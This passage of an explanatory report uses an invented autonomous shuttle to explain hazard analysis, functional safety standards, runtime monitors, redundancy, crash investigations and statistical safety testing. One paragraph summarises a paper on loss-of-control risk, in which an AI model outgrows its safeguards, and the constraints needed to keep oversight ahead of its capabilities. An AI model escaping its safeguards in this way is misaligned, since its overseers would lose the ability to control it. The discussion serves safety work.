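| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The computer brakes when the shuttle is already too close to stop |
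| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The computer releases the brakes while the person is still crossing |

Finally, the analysts look for scenarios that could lead to each unsafe command. Suppose a shuttle waits beside a woman on the kerb because the computer cannot tell whether she wants to cross. She steps into the road, but the remote operator's video is one second old and still shows her standing on the kerb, so the operator presses "proceed". The designers assumed an operator would have a better view than the camera, so the computer gives the operator's command priority over a low pedestrian score, and the shuttle moves off and hits her.

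No part of the system has failed in this accident. The video delay is within specification, the score is reasonable for a half-hidden person, and the operator followed the training. Analysts using FMEA could find this scenario only if someone happened to list "video one second old" as a failure. Analysts using STPA find it by asking when "proceed" would be unsafe and what the operator can see at that moment. They might then add a constraint that an operator's command never overrides the detection of a person within five metres.

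STPA can also cover losses other than injury. *E-LENS* (2025), which uses the method to check AI systems against ethical requirements, includes loss of fairness among its examples. STPA therefore suits prEN 18228, which covers fundamental rights. However, STPA doesn't produce probabilities, so a team that finds a hundred unsafe commands needs another way to decide which to deal with first. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026), on an AI aid for operators who deal with hydrogen leaks, describes STPA as a complement to older techniques. Using STPA with FMEA seems sensible for the shuttle too.

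### Have AI developers taken this up?

For *From Plane Crashes to Algorithmic Harm* (2023), Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 industry practitioners about how they managed the social and ethical risks of machine learning, and collected their first reactions to FMEA and STPA. The study found existing practice disjointed and inconsistent. It concluded that both methods could give it structure, but that the fast pace of the industry would make them hard to adopt. Because the interviews recorded first reactions, they are weak evidence of how well the methods work in use.

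Researchers have since tried STPA on AI systems. In 2024 Rismani and colleagues applied it to three types of machine learning, from simple statistical prediction to generative models, and found that it needed only a few adaptations. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) analyzes a hazard in which an AI model outgrows its safeguards. It reverses the hazard to get a constraint that safeguards must always match or exceed the model's actual capabilities. A further constraint is that if the safeguards fall behind, the system must detect the gap and either strengthen them or restrict the model.

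*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends that AI companies without a structured method start with a small trial, in which one or two people analyse a single threat. Someone already working in system safety could learn the method within a few weeks. The paper also recommends that companies name their hazard analysis method in their published safety frameworks. This would take little effort and would let outsiders judge whether the analysis was thorough.

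These studies show that people can apply STPA to AI and derive sensible constraints from it. As with IEEE 7000, showing that the method finds more of the important problems would require comparing teams that use it with teams that don't, and checking their findings against what went wrong once the systems were in use.

### What hazard analysis misses

Both methods depend on what the analysts think to include. FMEA covers only the failures they list, and STPA covers only the controllers they draw. Some hazards appear only after launch. After a few months, local teenagers may learn that the shuttle always stops and start stepping in front of it for fun, which makes passengers fall more often.

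A company can estimate how many hazards it has missed by having two teams look for them separately. Suppose one team lists 40 hazards and the other lists 30, with 20 on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards, so its 30 are probably about half of the total. That suggests there are about 60 hazards, of which the teams have found 50 and missed about 10. The true number is likely to be higher, because people with similar training tend to overlook the same things.

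Once the shuttles are running, a missed hazard shows up as an incident or near miss that matches nothing on the hazard list. If remote operators stop shuttles 50 times in a month and 12 of those stops match no listed hazard, the analysis is far from complete. A list that hasn't changed since launch, despite four software changes, is also a bad sign.

Tests often miss the same hazards as the analysis. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 standardised safety tests for AI and found that 170 of them, or 81%, covered only known risks that the designers had defined in advance. Only two looked for entirely unforeseen behaviour. A model can therefore do very well on such tests and still be dangerous in ways the designers did not anticipate. Just 36 of the tests distinguished between levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled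 reason for the levels.

### Rating two of the shuttle's hazards

Car engineers rate hazards using ISO 26262, the industry's functional safety standard. Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, life-threatening or fatal injuries. Exposure runs from E0 to E4, where E4 is a situation that takes up more than about a tenth of operating time. Controllability runs from C0 to C3, where C3 means the people involved would find it difficult or impossible to avoid the harm. The three ratings together give a safety integrity level from A to D, with D the strictest. This level determines how reliable a safety function must be and how rigorously engineers must develop it.

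Missed braking rates S3, because a shuttle can kill a pedestrian even at 25 km/h, and E4, because people are near the road for most of the day. Controllability is C3, because the shuttle has no driver to step in and a pedestrian who has not noticed it cannot jump clear. Together, these ratings give level D.

Needless hard braking also rates E4 and C3, since passengers stand on most trips and get no warning. It rates S2, for severe injuries that people will probably survive, such as a broken hip. Together these ratings give level C. Adding the three numbers reproduces the standard's table: 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. If the company allowed only seated, belted passengers, the severity might fall to S1 and the level to B.

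These levels apply to malfunctions, such as a computer crash, and neither D nor C specifies how many pedestrians the learned component may miss. A companion standard from 2022, ISO 21448, applies when the component works without a malfunction but still misses a man carrying a mattress.

### Trading one hazard for the other

That number depends partly on the threshold for the pedestrian score. With a low threshold, the shuttle brakes for almost everyone and also for shadows and litter bins. With a high threshold, the ride is smooth and the shuttle misses more people. If someone steps into the shuttle's path once an hour, the daytime results might look like this:

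| Threshold | Missed brakings per 1,000 hours | Needless hard brakings per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 8 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 1 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 prevents 0.8 missed brakings per 1,000 hours and adds 32 needless brakings. If a tenth of missed brakings cause a death or serious injury, the lower threshold prevents 0.08 of these per 1,000 hours. It reduces the total number of deaths and serious injuries only if fewer than 0.08 / 32, or 1 in 400, of the needless brakings seriously injure a passenger. The engineers can't work this out from the hazard levels, because always favouring the level D hazard would push the threshold down until the shuttle hardly moved. The total also counts harm to passengers, who chose to board a driverless shuttle, the same as harm to pedestrians, who had no say.

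Uber's engineers faced the same choice before the fatal crash in Tempe. According to US accident investigators, they were worried about false alarms, so they programmed the car to wait one second before braking hard for a sudden hazard.

None of the three thresholds makes the shuttle safe enough by itself. Even at 0.3, the component fails to trigger the brakes once every 5,000 hours, or about once a year for a shuttle that runs 14 hours a day. The company will need safeguards that do not depend on the learned component.

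### Four rules for acceptable risk

Engineers and regulators use several rules to decide when to stop adding safeguards. British safety law requires employers to make risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Since a 1949 case about a coal mine, courts have taken this to mean that an employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

A stricter rule is to reduce risk as far as possible. In its strictest form, cost is no excuse at all.

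A third rule, long used by French railways, requires the new system to be no worse than the present one. Passengers find this easy to understand, but the result depends on what the new system is compared with. The town could compare its shuttle with the old bus line, the average driver, or a sober and attentive driver. The shuttle could also match the bus line's total number of injuries and still injure more wheelchair users.

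Finally, a regulator can set a fixed numerical limit. *Risk acceptance criteria*, from the EU's railway agency, describes such criteria as showing when a risk is low enough to need no immediate further reduction. EU railway rules from 2015 set a limit of one failure per billion operating hours for technical failures that could directly cause an accident with many deaths. EU rules from 2022 on automated driving give an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours. This figure is based on accident data for existing road vehicles, so the rules combine a numerical limit with a comparison to the present system. Very low limits are impractical to check by counting accidents. A fleet of 100 shuttles that each run 5,000 hours a year would need 20 years to complete 10 million hours. Frontier models have hardly any accident record, and developers usually define their thresholds by what a model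 can do.

The four rules can give different answers to the same question. Suppose the fleet of 100 shuttles, with its planned safeguards, would cause 0.4 deaths over ten years, or 5 million hours. The old bus line would have caused 0.5. Thermal cameras would cost €1 million and cut the shuttles' figure to 0.2. Adding a second set of laser sensors would cost another €20 million and cut it to 0.15. Governments often put a money value on preventing a death when they plan road improvements. If that value is €4 million, the cameras are worth €0.8 million and the extra laser sensors €0.2 million.

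| Rule | Thermal cameras | Laser sensors |
|---|---|---|
| As low as reasonably practicable | Required, at 1.25 times their value | Not required, at 100 times their value |
| As far as possible, ignoring cost | Required | Required |
| No worse than the bus line (0.5 deaths) | Not required | Not required |
| At most one death per 20 million hours (0.25 deaths) | Required | Not required |

### Does the AI Act demand the impossible?

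The risk management article in the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act required providers of high-risk systems to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible" through design. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) argued in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* that this was unworkable. A provider can always add another safeguard, so a rule that ignores cost sets no point at which to stop. The team behind the hiring tool, for example, could keep paying assessors to label another thousand applications.

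Their best evidence comes from medical devices. In 2010 the Commission objected to a risk management standard that treated "as far as possible" much like ALARP. A revised text then required manufacturers to reduce all risks "without there being room for economic considerations". The industry group for notified bodies reported that it was no longer clear when manufacturers should stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised their clients to keep weighing costs but to put the analysis in a separate document, so a rule meant to be strict led companies to hide their reasoning.

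In practice, assessors accepted "state of the art" safeguards as proof that a manufacturer had done everything possible. Fraser and Bello y Villarino consider the term nearly circular because it seems to mean whatever the industry currently regards as good practice. The objection also applies to prEN 18228, because a note in the draft describes the state of the art as what is "currently and generally accepted as good practice".

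Lawmakers changed the wording before they adopted the Act in 2024. Article 9 now requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as technically feasible" through design and development. It covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, and calls for "appropriate and targeted" measures. These changes largely follow amendments from the Council and the Parliament that Fraser and Bello y Villarino had discussed, favouring the Parliament's approach. The Parliament wanted the remaining risk to be "reasonably judged to be acceptable", but the final text drops "reasonably" and does not say who makes this judgment or whether they may consider cost.

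*Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes filling the gap by interpreting the Act's terms, including "state of the art" and acceptable residual risk, using precaution, proportionality and ALARP. The effort a provider must make would then depend on how severe and how uncertain the risk is. This would give the team behind the hiring tool a reason to stop labelling applications at some point. The interpretation is plausible because proportionality is an established principle of EU law, but a court could still decide that "technically feasible" does not allow providers to take cost into account.

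The company knows its costs much better than any assessor and gains from overstating them, while the people at risk get no share of the savings. These are good reasons to check the company's cost figures, but weaker reasons to keep cost out of the decision, since the medical device companies went on weighing costs anyway, in documents that no assessor saw.

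## Designing a safe system around a learned component

With more training data, the shuttle's detector would miss fewer people, but it would probably still miss some, so the engineers have to design a vehicle that stays safe when the detector is wrong. Much of the method comes from functional safety, a field that developed around chemical plants, railways and car electronics. As before, the shuttle's numbers are invented.

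### Failure rates for hardware

The ISO/IEC technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) starts from three steps in IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety. Engineers should first make the design less dangerous, then add guards and protective devices, and rely on information for users last. Functional safety belongs to the second step. Its basic unit is the safety function, which responds to a particular hazardous event by bringing the machine to a safe state or keeping it there. Emergency braking when a person is in the shuttle's path is a safety function.

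IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level, from 1 to 4, and each level has a band of failure rates:

| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures, for functions in frequent use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | One per 100,000 to 1 million hours |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | One per 1 million to 10 million hours |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | One per 10 million to 100 million hours |
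| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | One per 100 million to 1 billion hours |

The middle column applies to functions that a plant needs no more than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown. The shuttle may need its emergency brakes every hour, so the right-hand column applies to them.

Under ISO 26262, the version for cars, random hardware failures should defeat a level D safety function, such as the shuttle's emergency braking, less than once in 100 million hours. The limit for levels B and C is once in 10 million hours, and level A has no limit. Engineers add up the failure rates of the parts and subtract the failures that self-tests catch. If a brake controller fails once in 2 million hours and its self-test catches 99% of those failures in time, an uncaught failure occurs once in 200 million hours, which is within the level D limit.

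This arithmetic works because hardware mostly fails at random. Identical parts tend to fail at different times and for unrelated reasons, so records from thousands of them give a fair estimate of how often they fail.

A missed pedestrian is usually a systematic failure, which ISO/IEC define as one that follows from a definite cause and can be removed only by changing the design, manufacturing, procedures or similar factors. If the detector misses a man carrying a mattress, it will miss him again in the same light, and so will every other shuttle in the fleet. How often this happens depends on how often people carry mattresses along the route, so a supplier cannot state a failure rate for the network alone.

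A fleet of 100 shuttles runs 500,000 hours a year. If its hardware just met the level D target, the fleet would have a dangerous hardware failure about once in 200 years. With the threshold at 0.5, its detectors would miss someone 500 times a year even if no hardware failed.

Functional safety standards address systematic failures in ordinary software by prescribing development methods instead of target failure rates. A higher safety level requires stricter coding rules, more reviews and more thorough tests. Many of these methods need a complete specification and readable code, and a learned component has neither. According to ISO/IEC, mature functional safety standards do not yet cover AI, and some explicitly forbid it.

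### When nothing has broken

ISO 21448 covers harm that a vehicle causes while every part works as designed. The cause may be a gap in the specification, such as when the designers never considered someone crawling after a dropped phone, or a performance limit, such as a camera that can't handle low sun. A triggering condition is the feature of the situation that exposes the weakness.

Engineers sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They deal with the known hazardous scenarios by improving the vehicle or restricting its use, and search for unknown ones with simulations, track tests and road trials. Before release, they have to argue that the risk from both groups is acceptably low. This approach suits the detector much better than a hardware failure rate does. Its weakness is that nobody can directly count the unknown hazardous scenarios.

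### Where the AI sits in the system

The ISO/IEC report TR 5469 covers three arrangements. AI can be part of the safety function, as when the shuttle's detector triggers the emergency brakes. Conventional safeguards can surround a machine that AI controls, as when a neural network drives the shuttle and a laser scanner with a few lines of fixed logic stops it. Engineers can also use AI as a design tool, for instance to write the brake controller's code, with no AI on board the shuttle.

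A finer scale of six usage levels describes how much the safety function depends on the AI. The wording below follows the identical Indian edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), with examples added for the shuttle.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Shuttle example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, where it can make automated decisions | The detector triggers the emergency brakes |
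| A2 | In the safety system, without automated decisions | A network looks for faults in the brake sensors |
| B1 | Only in development, for a function that can make automated decisions | AI writes the code that decides when to brake |
| B2 | Only in development, without automated decisions | AI suggests test scenarios |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | A network slows the shuttle near crowds, so it needs emergency braking less often |
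| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A network predicts passenger numbers |

A second scale grades the technology. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology using existing functional safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, such as extra testing. For Class III, no known set of methods reduces the risk enough, so the scheme allows it only at level D.

The scheme is clear at the extremes but less helpful for the shuttle's detector. It puts deep learning models in Class II or Class III without a sharp test for choosing between them, and the classification determines whether the detector may control the brakes.

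Level D is the most attractive to developers because the existing standards apply and the model may even keep learning in service. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* assigns this level to an AI tool for ship refuelling, on the grounds that the conventional shutdown system works independently of the AI. The tool forecasts how leaking gas will spread, so that operators can act before that system trips. However, the forecasts are meant to make shutdowns rarer, and TR 5469's own example of level C is a technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. Level C therefore seems a better fit, and it could bring extra requirements.

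In *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, Tan (2026) tested AI as a design tool on a section of an aircraft wing. An AI model wrote a program to generate the part's geometry, and the program passed all 23 automatic checks on the first try. Conventional software then calculated the stresses. The results looked good, but there was too little evidence that the calculation was fine-grained enough to trust, so Tan's procedure referred the decision to an engineer. One successful run is weak evidence of how often AI would get such a program wrong. Tan also points out that a checker can apply its formal rules perfectly even when those rules omit something the engineers needed.

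Because TR 5469 is only a technical report, nobody can certify a shuttle against it. ISO and IEC are developing it into TS 22440, a technical specification, which can contain requirements but ranks below a full International Standard. They began with a single document but deleted that project in May 2024, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Requirements*. The current series has three parts, which cover requirements, guidance and examples. AI experts from SC 42 are writing it with IEC's functional safety committee, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*. Comments on a draft of the examples closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, and in October the hydrogen paper still described TS 22440 as under development.

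### What carmakers and aircraft makers do

Since December 2024, carmakers have had their own document, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or PAS 8800. It adapts ISO 26262 for malfunctions of an AI system and extends ISO 21448 for cases where the system performs badly without malfunctioning. It also covers AI that ISO 21448 leaves out, such as a network that controls an engine. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies PAS 8800 to software that estimates a battery's charge. Engineers break the vehicle's safety requirements down into requirements for the AI system, and revise both as they learn what the AI can do.

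The main additions concern data. Developers treat a dataset much like a manufactured part, with its own requirements, safety analysis, verification and maintenance. For the shuttle, one requirement might be that the dataset include 2,000 images of people carrying large objects, a third of them taken at dusk. An engineer can check whether the dataset meets that requirement, but choosing the number 2,000 still takes judgment.

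PAS 8800 does not specify how good the detector must be. ISO says AI has too many uses, and changes too fast, for detailed requirements that would make the remaining risk acceptable. Each project has to make its own argument that the risk is acceptable, so two shuttle companies could both follow the document and accept very different miss rates. ISO is at an early stage of developing a full standard. It registered the project for the standard's general requirements in October 2026, according to its *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, and plans later parts on specific methods such as machine learning.

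Makers of safety-critical aircraft software normally trace each requirement to the source code and back, which they can't do with learned weights. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, has therefore developed "learning assurance", which controls the data and the training. EASA (2026) explains in a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators that a model's behaviour can't be separated from the data and learning process behind it.

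Under learning assurance, engineers first define the conditions in which the system will operate and show that the data represent those conditions. They check the labels, record the training settings, and keep separate data for training, tuning and final testing, so that the final test uses data the model has never processed. They test the model again after converting it to run on the aircraft's computer, because the conversion can change its outputs. EASA proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in November 2025.

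Two industry bodies are writing a matching standard. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes a draft that covers only models that are trained on labelled examples before installation and do not learn in flight. The draft also excludes functions above development assurance level C. These levels run from A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, to E, where it has no effect on safety. A failure at level C might injure people but should not kill them. Under that limit, the shuttle company could not leave emergency braking to its detector alone. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The bodies had aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* now gives a target of 31 December.

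### Limiting where and how fast the shuttle runs

The simplest safeguard is to keep the shuttle out of conditions it handles badly. Engineers call the permitted conditions the operational design domain. On the commuter route described earlier, a daytime-only service would cut the detector's miss rate from 10.5 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. But half the encounters on that route happen at dusk, so the town would still need a bus to take people home from work.

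The shuttle must also be able to tell when it has reached a limit, or the limit won't protect anyone. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) derives safety requirements for a module that detects the edge of a vehicle's operating area. If the module is a learned component, its errors need safeguards too.

Lower speed helps almost everywhere. If the shuttle takes half a second to react and then brakes firmly at 4 metres per second squared, it needs about 9.5 metres to stop from 25 km/h and just over 4 metres from 15 km/h. But a 3-kilometre trip takes 12 minutes at the lower speed instead of 7.

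### A simple monitor that can override

A runtime monitor is a separate device or program that checks the learned component while it operates and can overrule it. The shuttle's monitor could be a laser scanner that triggers the brakes for any solid object within stopping distance. Engineers can specify and test this logic with ordinary methods. The shuttle would stop for the man with the mattress even if it didn't recognise him as a person, but it would also stop for an overhanging branch.

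In *Taming Silent Failures* (2025), Yang and Wang tested a monitor that checks the network's output. They used a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator, with 100 ordinary runs and 100 difficult ones with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. Their rule was that anything classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres must keep a confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90% of video frames. The detector broke this rule without giving any warning in 31 of the difficult runs, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. In one, glare hid a pedestrian for 12 frames, and the monitor raised an alarm because a pedestrian it was already tracking had vanished. The monitor used less than 0.1% of the detector's computing time.

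With only 31 failures, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 99%. There were no false alarms in the ordinary runs, but Yang and Wang calculate that the true rate could be as high as 3.6%. If each of the shuttle's hourly encounters counts as one run, that would mean up to 36 needless brakings per 1,000 hours, in addition to the 8 that the detector causes at a threshold of 0.5. The 3.6% figure also excludes the difficult runs, where false alarms are more likely. The experiment didn't measure how many collisions the alarms would prevent.

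In the two failures that the monitor missed, the detector had labelled a pedestrian with high confidence as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang propose a new rule that a real pedestrian must never receive such a label. A simulator records which objects are pedestrians, but a vehicle on the road has no such record, so the monitor would need another source of information, such as a second sensor, to apply the rule there.

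The hydrogen paper, from October 2026, combines a monitor with a check on incoming data and a stated uncertainty for each forecast. On recorded gas releases in an open-ended channel, the average error in predicted concentration was about 0.018, compared with a sensor precision of ±0.01. The stated uncertainties matched the actual errors well, which would help an operator decide when to trust a forecast. However, the data did not come from a ship, and the results do not show that operators would act on the uncertainties in time.

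Yang and Wang also argue that monitors could make certification easier. ISO 26262 lets engineers split a level D requirement between two independent elements, and Yang and Wang suggest a monitor at level B. Under the standard, though, a level B monitor is enough only if the network also meets level B. If the network cannot meet any level, the monitor has to meet level D by itself.

### Two channels with a shared weakness

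Suppose the shuttle gets a second channel, a thermal camera with its own network, and brakes if either channel detects a person. Each channel misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000. If the misses were independent, both channels would miss the same pedestrian in 1 case in a million (0.001 × 0.001).

In practice, some misses have a shared cause. Thick fog can hide a person from both cameras. If one supplier collected the training images for both networks, wheelchair users may be scarce in both sets. Engineers use the Greek letter β for the share of a channel's misses that come from shared causes. If *p* is each channel's miss rate, then:

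joint miss rate = β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

With β at 5%, this is 0.00005 + 0.00095², or about 1 in 20,000, which is some fifty times worse than one in a million. If someone steps out in front of each shuttle once an hour, the fleet would miss about 25 people a year instead of one every two years. Almost all of the joint rate comes from the shared causes, so another channel with the same weakness is nearly worthless:

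| Design | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|
| Two channels, 5% of misses shared | 1 in 20,000 |
| Three channels, the same 5% shared by all | 1 in 20,000 |
| Two channels, 1% of misses shared | 1 in 91,000 |
| Two channels, no shared misses | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The company would do better to spend its money on making the channels different from each other, for example by replacing the thermal camera with radar and buying the training data from another supplier.

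Nobody has a dependable value of β for neural networks. For hardware, engineers often assume between 1% and 10%. Software has a worse record. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published tests of 27 separately written versions of the same program, which failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. Tan cites a recent study of more than 350 language models that found substantially correlated errors. Among the larger and more accurate models, errors were highly correlated even between models from different companies. Pedestrian detectors may behave differently, but 5% could easily be too low.

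A second channel also adds false alarms. If each channel causes 8 needless hard brakings per 1,000 hours, two channels could cause up to 16. The shuttle could instead brake only when both channels agree, but then it would miss about 2 pedestrians in 1,000, nearly twice as many as with one channel. Three channels with a majority vote reduce this trade-off but require more hardware and more software to maintain.

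### Stopping, or handing over to a person

Detecting a problem is useful only if the shuttle can then do something safe. The usual fallback for a slow vehicle is to stop. That works on a quiet street but not on a level crossing, and a shuttle stopped at the hospital entrance could block an ambulance. Yang and Wang describe switching to a backup system or continuing with reduced performance, such as at a lower speed, as alternatives. A backup that can drive is expensive because the company has to build, test and maintain a second way of controlling the shuttle.

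A fallback can also be dangerous. In San Francisco in October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise hit a woman whom another car had knocked into its path. The taxi stopped, but then started to pull over because its software had misclassified the collision, and it dragged her about six metres.

The remote operator the company already employs can't take control fast enough to prevent a sudden collision. The video reaches the operator one second late, and even an alert person might need another second and a half to react. A shuttle at 25 km/h travels about 17 metres in that time, so the operator can't stop it from hitting someone who steps out 10 metres ahead. Operators are better suited to less urgent decisions, such as whether a waiting shuttle may pass a parked lorry.

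EASA warns that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough. The person needs a workable role, with training, alerts and a way to take over and recover. Automation that rarely fails makes oversight harder. Tan cites research in which both novices and experts became complacent when overseeing automated systems, and training alone did not prevent the resulting errors.

### How Uber removed its safeguards

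The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018 could have had most of these safeguards, but the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that Uber had switched off, delayed or weakened them.

The car was a Volvo with its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever its test software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Uber's sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, early enough for the car to stop from its speed of about 70 km/h. But each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road.

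The software identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber's one-second delay before hard braking then used up most of the remaining time. After the delay, the design allowed full braking only if it could prevent the collision. Otherwise the car would sound an alert and slow gradually, even though harder braking might have made the impact less severe.

The only remaining safeguard was the operator, who was looking at a phone. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one a few months earlier. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash. It also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and failure to guard against their complacency.

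Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its own braking system switched on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and slowed to below 16 km/h in the other three. Volvo stood to benefit from that result, but Uber also changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's system could stay on. It removed the one-second delay and put a second person back in the car as well.

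## Testing the system and arguing that it is safe

A shuttle with two kinds of sensor, a simple monitor and a low speed limit may be safe enough to carry passengers, but the company still has to show that it is. Tests are good at finding faults but much worse at showing that a rare accident will stay rare, because that can take more trials than anyone can run. Companies therefore combine test results with other evidence in a written argument called a safety case. As before, the shuttle's numbers are invented.

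### The rule of three

Suppose testers move a dummy into the shuttle's path *n* times, and the shuttle brakes every time. If the chance of a miss in each trial is *p*, the chance of completing all *n* trials without a miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The testers can rule out any value of *p* that would make such a perfect result very unlikely, and the usual cut-off is 5%. The borderline value of *p* satisfies:

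(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After *n* trials without a failure, the testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. For example, 3,000 trials without a failure support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. If there is one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*.

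A detector has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. One that misses 1 person in 1,000 on average would fail the 3,000-trial test 95% of the time. One that misses 1 in 10,000 would pass about 75% of the time.

The rule also works for hours of operation. The hardware target for the shuttle's emergency braking was less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. To show this by testing alone, the company would need 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years for one shuttle running day and night. The fleet of 100 shuttles, each running 5,000 hours a year, would need 600 years. Engineers can calculate the failure rate of hardware from the failure rates of its parts, but they cannot do this for a neural network.

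### What breaks the rule

The rule assumes that the trials are independent, that they match the situations the shuttle will meet in service, that the system stays the same, and that someone notices every failure. Moving the same dummy across the same stretch of road 3,000 times is closer to one trial than to 3,000. If the testers work only by day, their result does not apply at dusk.

Strictly speaking, a software update resets the count to zero. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis in several US cities, recalled its software in December 2025. Cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes set off again while its red lights were still flashing, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. According to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, the recall covered software released from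 20 August 2025 onwards, which suggests that an update introduced the fault. Waymo had by then run a driverless service for about five years.

The repair needed testing too. Waymo updated the software on 17 November and said it believed the cars now handled school buses better than human drivers. But Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the Austin school district counted five more incidents that month after Waymo said it had made the changes. A year later, the regulator opened a review of 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the repair was complete. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des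 infractions* (2026). This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the violations have stopped, because a car can pass a bus illegally without getting a citation.

A new setting can undermine an old record in the same way. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo cars on faster roads might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop. NHTSA reports that while engineers worked on a permanent repair, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps, which shrank the operational design domain.

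If a company restarted its count of miles after every update, no version would collect enough to show how safe it is. Waymo pools the results of all its releases, so its record is better evidence of how well the company develops and releases software than of how safe the current version is. Waymo (2026) gives some support for trusting that process, reporting that crash rates stayed low after the company added airports and expanded in Atlanta, where the roads and traffic differ from those in its older cities.

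### Four places to get evidence

Simulation is the cheapest source of evidence. The shuttle company can run a million encounters overnight, including ones too dangerous to stage, and repeat them after every update. The weakness is that simulated pedestrians and glare behave as programmers expect them to. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced each driver with its software. It reports that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had caused it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The second figure is more informative, because replacing a drunk or speeding driver would prevent many crashes even if the software had no special skill at avoiding them.

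Staged tests use the real vehicle, with its real cameras and brakes, on a closed track. They are slower than simulation, and the testers choose the situations. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. The system showed 6 of the 14 driving skills they tested and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as the average human driver. The tests also uncovered dangerous situations that nobody had listed beforehand. Testers can quickly detect a system this far below the human level, but they need far more testing to tell whether a system is slightly better or slightly worse than human drivers.

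In supervised operation, the shuttle drives its real route with a trained employee on board who can take over. The shuttle encounters real pedestrians and weather, but each time the employee brakes, the company has to work out what the shuttle would have done otherwise. If the company counts only collisions, an unsafe shuttle will look safe when the employee is good at preventing them.

Records from normal service are the most realistic evidence, but the company can collect them only after it has exposed the public to the risk. Crash records also leave out dangerous behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone, such as a car passing a stopped school bus when no child is crossing.

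Evidence from any of these sources needs an estimate of how often each situation occurs. Yu and colleagues found that 79% of the AI safety tests they reviewed rely mainly or entirely on the share of answers that pass, and that such tests usually give no margin of error. In their example, a language model refused 98% of requests related to self-harm and 95% of hateful ones. Given how often users make such requests, it would fail to refuse a self-harm request in about 1 of every 100,000 queries and a hateful one in about 7. The shuttle's testers have to make the same adjustment when a tenth of their trials involve a mattress, because hardly anyone on the route carries one.

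### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes more about its safety than any other driverless car company. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas and on the same types of road, excluding motorways. It gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most. The counts include every crash that involved a Waymo car, whoever was at fault.

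| Type of crash | Expected at human rates | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% fewer |
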